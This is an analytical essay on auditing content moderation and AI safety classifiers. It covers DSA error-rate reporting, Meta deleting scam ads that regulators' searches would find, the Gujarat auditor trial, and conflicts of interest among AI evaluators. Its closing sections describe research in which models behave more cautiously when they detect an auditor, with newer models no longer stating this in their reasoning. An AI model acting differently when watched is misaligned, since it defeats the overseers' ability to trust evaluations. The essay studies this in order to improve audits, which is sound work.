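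EY's certificate for the prevalence figure has a similar gap. EY could check that Meta had drawn its samples and combined the labels as it said, but EY did not certify that the labels were correct. If Meta's reviewers had missed half of the hateful posts in the sample, the real prevalence would have been twice the published figure, even with a correct calculation.

Facebook had also asked outside academics whether these were sensible things to measure. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Facebook, 2019) summarises their review, which found prevalence, the proactive rate and the count of items acted on to be reasonable measures. The academics also judged Facebook's checks on its reviewers well designed, "if executed as described". Neither this review nor the separate one that approved the arithmetic gave the public an outside estimate of how much hate speech the classifiers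 missed. Facebook staff had already made their own estimates, which the public learned of from a leak.

Sarang writes that "no company should grade its own homework". EY checked that Meta had calculated its moderation figures correctly, but those figures still relied on the judgments of Meta's own reviewers.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes some of this disclosure compulsory. Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break the indicators down by official EU language.

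The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this allows deficient reporting, because ordinary accuracy is misleading when harmful content is rare. The European Commission has since introduced a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. The first reports to use it cover July to December 2025.

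Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for eight platforms. Four of them are in the table below. The last column is a consistency check on the other three. If one set of decisions produced all three figures, they also fix the base rate *b*, the share of items in the set that broke the rules. With accuracy *a*, precision *p* and recall *r*,

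*b* = (1 − *a*) ÷ (1 − *r* + *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible (145%) |

YouTube's figures show why Wei was worried. Its automated systems had a recall of 0.0015, meaning they caught 15 of every 10,000 violations, yet their accuracy was 98.9%. Software that never flagged anything would also have scored about 98.9%. A recall this low seems more likely to reflect an unusual definition than a useless classifier, especially as YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements.

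TikTok's figures have the opposite problem, because they fit together only if about 96% of the items broke the rules, which can't be true of everything people post on TikTok. Its recall also matches the share of actions against violating content that its automated systems took without human review in the same period, which Social Media Today reports was 93.8%. TikTok may therefore have entered the automated share of its removals as recall. Like Facebook's proactive rate, that share leaves out the videos that nobody removed.

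Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same decisions. That precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 0.89, and Snapchat reported less. There may be an innocent explanation, such as averaging results from different countries or systems, but readers still can't tell how its classifier performs.

Facebook's recall of 0.52 looks poor next to TikTok's 0.938, but it is more believable, because the base rate it implies is realistic. A reader who ranked the platforms by recall might therefore penalise the company with the more informative figure. (The 0.52 can't be compared with the leaked estimates of 3–5%, which covered only hate speech and counted views.)

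Companies also measure mistakes in different ways. Meta's "enforcement precision" is the share of its removals that were correct, as Social Media Today explains. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% worldwide on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven was wrong. In March, Meta had said its mistakes were less than 0.1% of everything people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Both figures can be true because people produce hundreds of billions of items and Meta removes few of them. If people produced 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals.

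TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", the same figure as its precision in the table. The meaning of this figure depends on who confirmed the decisions. For instance, if TikTok counted a decision as wrong only after a user had appealed successfully, mistakes that users didn't appeal would count as correct.

Users can take a disputed removal to an independent body, which provides a small outside check. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Outside reviewers therefore rejected many decisions that platforms were prepared to defend, but 52% isn't the error rate for all removals, because people mostly contest decisions that look wrong to them.

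The breakdown by language was also patchy. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while X covered seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of posts.

The law requires platforms both to publish figures on their moderation and to submit a record of each decision to a public database, so Trujillo and colleagues could check some claims using only public data. YouTube reported taking 29.95 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the database contained only 0.17 million. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark a single decision in the database as fully automated. All eight platforms had substantial inconsistencies of this kind.

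The European Commission welcomed the new template in March 2026 because it lets readers easily compare how many moderation decisions each platform makes, but comparing platforms' error rates is still mostly impossible.

### The yearly audits

Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms and search engines to have an independent auditor check every year whether they have met their duties, including publishing error rates. If the audit result is negative, the platform must take corrective measures and report on them. Firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte do the audits.

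These audits test compliance, which limits what they can show about a classifier. Article 15 requires a platform to publish indicators of accuracy but sets no minimum. A platform can therefore comply with a recall of 0.0015 if it calculated the figure properly, and it can fail for omitting the figure even if its recall is excellent.

KPMG (2026) compared audit reports and found that results were steadily improving, but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. KPMG is itself an auditor and has an interest in the system's reputation, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these two weaknesses. The errors that Trujillo and colleagues found support its view of transparency reporting.

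Scott and Jahangir (2026) reviewed the latest risk assessments and audits in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. They describe the documents as legalistic, long and often hard to understand, and their outlet built an AI search tool to help people read them.

Researchers have been more critical of the auditors' methods. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. It found that different auditors tested the same legal duty in very different ways, often without much technical depth. The study covered the rules on recommendations, advertising and minors, so its findings apply only indirectly to error rates.

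Solarova and colleagues trace the problem to methods from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, watch a procedure or repeat it themselves, and then conclude that a control worked at that moment. This suits an invoice approval process, which will probably work the same way next month, better than it suits a classifier, whose threshold, training and the content it screens can all change within days.

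Auditors can also end up relying on a platform's own explanations when they check its claims. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok told users that it had recommended a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok explains its recommendations would have missed that this explanation was false.

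One recommended audit method is to create simulated users and record how the platform treats them. To test a classifier this way, an auditor would post test content from ordinary-looking accounts, so the test would cover only content that the auditor can think of and lawfully post.

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) argues that auditors should instead draw samples of real content and judge it themselves. The Commission's detailed rules for these audits already recognise sampling as a method and require auditors to justify their sample sizes. The paper distinguishes between content that users have submitted but the platform hasn't yet moderated, and content that remains after moderation. The choice between them affects which error rates an auditor can calculate. If 1,000 harmful posts arrive and the platform removes 600, a sample of what remains can show roughly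 how common the other 400 are. To calculate that recall was 60%, an auditor needs a sample from before moderation or records of the removed posts.

The Commission has directed its public criticism mainly at platforms, not at the quality of the audits. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok hadn't given researchers adequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). It also preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram lacked simple ways to report illegal content and effective ways to challenge moderation decisions. The yearly audits cover all of these duties, so the Commission evidently doesn't treat an audit as settling whether a platform complies.

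Limited data access also makes it harder for outsiders to check moderation figures. Without enough posts to sample, researchers can compare a platform's figures with one another, as Trujillo and colleagues did, but they can't estimate what its classifiers miss.

### Meta's advertisement library

A company can also manage a public measure directly. Meta runs a public, keyword-searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms. Its staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library for scams as a "simple test" of the company's efforts. Reuters reported from internal documents at the end of 2025 how the staff responded. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) carries the full report.

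The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam advertisements. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent results from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams and making problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within a few months, staff found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on its last four days. A Japanese legislator publicly noted the improvement. Japan didn't introduce the rule Meta had feared, which would have forced the company to verify every advertiser's identity.

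Meta then extended the method to other countries, using lists of keywords meant to "mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that a search triggered a second enforcement check on the advertisements it returned.

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam advertisements is not misleading. He said Meta removes them from its systems altogether, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

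Stone is right that each deletion protected somebody, but the deletions can make the remaining problem look much smaller than it is. If a country has 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' usual searches would find 500 of them, deleting those 500 cuts the total by 5% but the regulators' count to zero. The count is then no longer evidence about the advertisements those searches miss, just as a classifier's score on a public test set is no longer evidence about its performance on other content once the developer has trained it on that set.

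The fall in user reports is better evidence, because Meta can't choose which scams people notice. But it isn't conclusive, since the number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is and whether users think it worthwhile. Regulators would learn more by taking a random sample of all the advertisements Meta had shown in their country from its delivery records, without telling Meta in advance which days they would pick.

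The Commission has asked Meta how it manages scam advertisements, and a Commission spokesperson told Reuters there were doubts about compliance. In March 2026 Meta began publishing figures on scams. It said it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is another proactive rate, so it excludes scam advertisements that Meta never found.

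## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do with their financial auditors. This gives the auditor a reason to keep its client happy. The best evidence on how much that distorts reports, and whether another arrangement works better, comes from factories in India.

### The Gujarat trial

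Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and boiler smoke, and reports the results to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly picked about half of 473 plants and changed the system for them for two years:

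1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

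The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably making up readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups. The table shows the approximate share of readings that were within the legal limit.

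| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors found only 7% of plants above the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, so auditors who made up readings apparently chose ones that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

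Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system's incentives, so the improvement didn't come from better firms taking the new jobs.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. The 0.21 also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The evidence that the new system made auditors more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the air and water much cleaner.

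Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because the first three started together. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus was added a year later, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks are a weak threat if auditors can still win clients through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for measurements. The old system produced false reports even though Gujarat already had some simpler safeguards. It licensed auditors, could remove the licence of any who filed false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

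### What carries over to classifiers?

Audits of safety classifiers have the same conflict of interest. A developer that chooses its auditor can avoid one that asks for the live logs or insists on a long attack test. Choosing reputable auditors may not solve this, since the same firms in Gujarat behaved well or badly depending on which system they worked under.

Classifier audits could also use back-checks, in which a second team relabels a random fifth of the messages without seeing the first team's labels. A regulator with many audit reports could look for results that cluster just above a target. If the target were 90% recall and most auditors reported between 90% and 92%, someone should repeat the measurements.

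However, measuring recall takes more judgment than measuring particles in smoke. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 90% and two honest auditors each test it on 200 different harmful messages. Chance alone will make their results differ by about 6 percentage points or more one time in twenty. Even if they use the same messages, they may disagree about which ones are harmful. An honest auditor could therefore lose an accuracy bonus unless both teams work from the same sample and a detailed policy.

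Attack tests are harder still to back-check. If the second team finds a jailbreak that the first one missed, the first team may have been lazy or less lucky. The classifier may also have changed between the two tests.

Random back-checks also work better in a large market. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who files five false reports has a 67% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 20% for an auditor who files only one. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a second team should probably recheck part of every audit.

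The biggest difference between auditing Gujarat's plants and auditing safety classifiers is the regulator. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. Duflo and colleagues think plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. No law sets a minimum recall for a safety classifier, so an honest report of poor recall might change nothing unless customers react to it.

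### Licensed private verifiers

Some proposals would keep a market for auditors and have the government license them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that governments decide what outcomes they want and require AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. They argue that legislators and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies accountable to the public. Private regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the government's goals.

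Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, proposes a voluntary scheme in which a developer that earns a certificate from a licensed "independent verification organisation" would get some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that such organisations could keep technical findings separate from political decisions. For a weapons classifier, the government might set a maximum acceptable risk, and the verifiers would work out which tests could show that a product stays within it.

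Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors would repeat what happened with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. If one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but a strict agency lost business immediately, while penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

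Suppose a verifier earns $1 million a year from a client, and a false certificate has a 5% chance of leading to a $5 million fine. The expected fine is $250,000, so the verifier makes more money by falsely certifying the product than by refusing and losing the client. The fine would have to exceed $20 million before refusing became more profitable, even counting only one year of the client's fees.

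Scholl argues mainly by analogy, but some evidence supports the argument. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The Gujarat trial also suggests that the threat of losing a licence isn't enough by itself to keep auditors honest.

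Scholl also worries that a business buying an AI system may prefer a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Someone who buys a building, by contrast, wants it to meet the fire code. The buyer's incentive depends on the classifier. A platform that buys a spam filter suffers from its mistakes every day, so it has good reason to want an honest test. A company that adds a chatbot to its website would suffer very little of the harm if someone used the same model to build a weapon.

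One fix for rating shopping is to assign verifiers at random, but Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. The accuracy bonus in Gujarat suggests a compromise. Auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could earn more by being accurate. A central fund could also give the most accurate verifiers more work. This would suit a classifier whose labels a second team can check, but it wouldn't help much with the risk of a rare catastrophe, because nobody could tell for years which verifier had been right.

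### The White House pledge and Accenture

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside check and a board committee to oversee the process. The outside check must come from "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

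Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord has no definition of independence, no qualifications for auditors and no rules on conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor could examine controls it helped to design without breaking any stated rule. The criticism is correct, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements.

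Anthropic had already chosen the consulting firm Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

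Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A report that Claude's safeguards are weak could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps to sell.

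On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and that it should not have "other significant commercial business with them" or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The condition on payment is weaker than the Gujarat reform, because a developer could still choose its evaluator and pay it a flat fee. An evaluator that wants its contract renewed might then soften its report.

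Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice, and that the work is too important and urgent to wait for a better source of funding. It says money should eventually come from a pool or from governments. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add other evaluators, and that Anthropic was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

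The urgency explains why Anthropic pays directly, but it doesn't explain well why Anthropic chose a business partner, since it could have paid a firm that doesn't sell Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

A common fund for outside audits would be cheap by this industry's standards. Auditing all six signatories at the most limited level Brundage and colleagues describe would cost at most $3.6 million by their estimate. Giving somebody the authority to collect the money and assign the auditors is harder than covering the cost.

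### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose differently, announcing agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialise in testing or understanding AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's reasons, which include giving the public a clearer view of how AI companies manage risk and supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

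These organisations are better placed than Accenture to criticise their host, but OpenAI still controls much of what they can examine. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

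The AI commentator thezvi quotes more of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

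Suppose an engineer tells an assessor that the company lowered the classifier's sensitivity for one large customer. Under these terms, the assessor would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate evidence before publishing the claim. That protects the company from gossip, but the evidence might be in a Slack conversation that the assessor can't read.

Three former OpenAI safety researchers say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them over how they shared information with outsiders, so they have a grievance as well as inside knowledge. Their concern is still reasonable, because an assessor can't ask for a document without knowing it exists.

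The published plans also don't include measuring how many harmful customer requests get past the misuse classifiers, which is the main subject of most classifier scores. The plans cover the training and internal use of OpenAI's models, the tests OpenAI uses for alignment, and the systems that watch for misbehaviour by the models. The presence of four assessors is therefore not evidence about how well the misuse classifiers work.

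### Access as a form of payment

An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives. However, NPR quotes METR's disclosure that access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Critics have also questioned METR's personal ties to Anthropic's staff and investors.

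Developers also control how much time evaluators get, which can limit what they find even if the developer doesn't influence their findings directly. The nonprofit SecureBio agreed to test one of OpenAI's Astra models for five business days before its release but got only four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

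Review rights give the developer another chance to influence a report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this, so readers can take it into account.

The table compares the two systems in Gujarat with two of the new arrangements.

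| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | Anthropic pays for the work, and Accenture also invests | METR says it takes no money from AI companies |
| Who must see that problems get fixed? | The state regulator | The state regulator | Under the accord, a committee of Anthropic's board | Under the accord, a committee of OpenAI's board |

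METR's arrangement removes the direct payment, but OpenAI still chose METR and agreed on the scope. If METR wrote a harsh report, OpenAI could choose another evaluator for the next assessment. Random assignment would remove that option, although the fund would have to exclude any evaluator that does other business with the developer.

Working inside a company can also make auditors less critical of it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies and warns that auditors will find it harder to criticise staff with whom they share an office and Friday drinks. But he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Rotating the auditors, or having a separate team write the final judgment, might reduce the problem while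 keeping that access.

### Improving only what the auditor measures

Even an auditor with no financial or personal ties to the companies it audits can produce a misleading result, because the companies may fix only what it tests. The public audits of face-analysis software are an example. In 2018 researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that predict a person's gender from a photograph, and found far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies had not chosen or paid the researchers, who used the same commercial services as any customer and published the companies' names.

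*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the named companies might have improved anyway. But the pattern suggests that auditors without inside access can still put pressure on a company by publishing their results.

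However, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) gave reasons to doubt that the improvement had carried over to tasks outside the audit, such as estimating age. A company can respond sincerely to an audit and still improve only what the auditor will measure again.

A safety classifier could improve in the same narrow way. Suppose an audit finds that it misses 40% of requests about explosives and 40% about poisons, but the published report mentions only explosives. The developer retrains the classifier and cuts the miss rate for explosives to 5%. A second audit that tests only explosives will show a large improvement, even though the classifier still misses 40% of requests about poisons. A repeat audit should therefore add topics the developer couldn't have predicted.

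### Behaving differently for the auditor

A company can also behave well only while the auditor is there. Plants in Gujarat knew when an auditor was coming and, as Duflo and colleagues note, could have run their pollution controls just for the visit. A developer could lower its classifier's threshold for the week of an audit. Unannounced tests from ordinary accounts, like the US government's covert tests of chatbots, make this much harder.

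An AI model may treat an auditor differently even if nobody at the company intends it. Krywko describes an experiment, published by Transluce in August 2026, in which researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but when the person seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason at greater length and more critically. Some older models wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so an auditor can't detect the problem just by reading the reasoning.

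The experiment tested general-purpose models, so its results may not apply to a small classifier that reads only one message. But many safety classifiers are language models that read whole conversations, which may contain clues about who is writing. And if the main model refuses more often when it detects an auditor, a test of the complete product will make the safeguards look stronger than they are for other users.

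An auditor can measure this by sending every message twice, once from an account that looks like an auditor's and once from an ordinary one. Suppose that the auditor does this with 1,000 harmful messages and gets the following invented result:

| | Blocked on the ordinary account | Allowed on the ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked on the auditor's account | 890 | 60 |
| Allowed on the auditor's account | 10 | 40 |

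The filter blocks 95% of the messages on the auditor's account and 90% on the ordinary one, so ordinary users get twice as many harmful messages through. The outcomes differed for 70 messages, with 60 blocked only on the auditor's account and 10 only on the ordinary one. If the filter treated both accounts alike, those 70 would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

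This method works only if activity on the ordinary account looks ordinary. The auditor's prompts may be unusually tidy or resemble a public test set, and a model could detect either. Chiodo recommends sampling how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that a random sample of real conversations doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems, so an audit also needs deliberate attacks.
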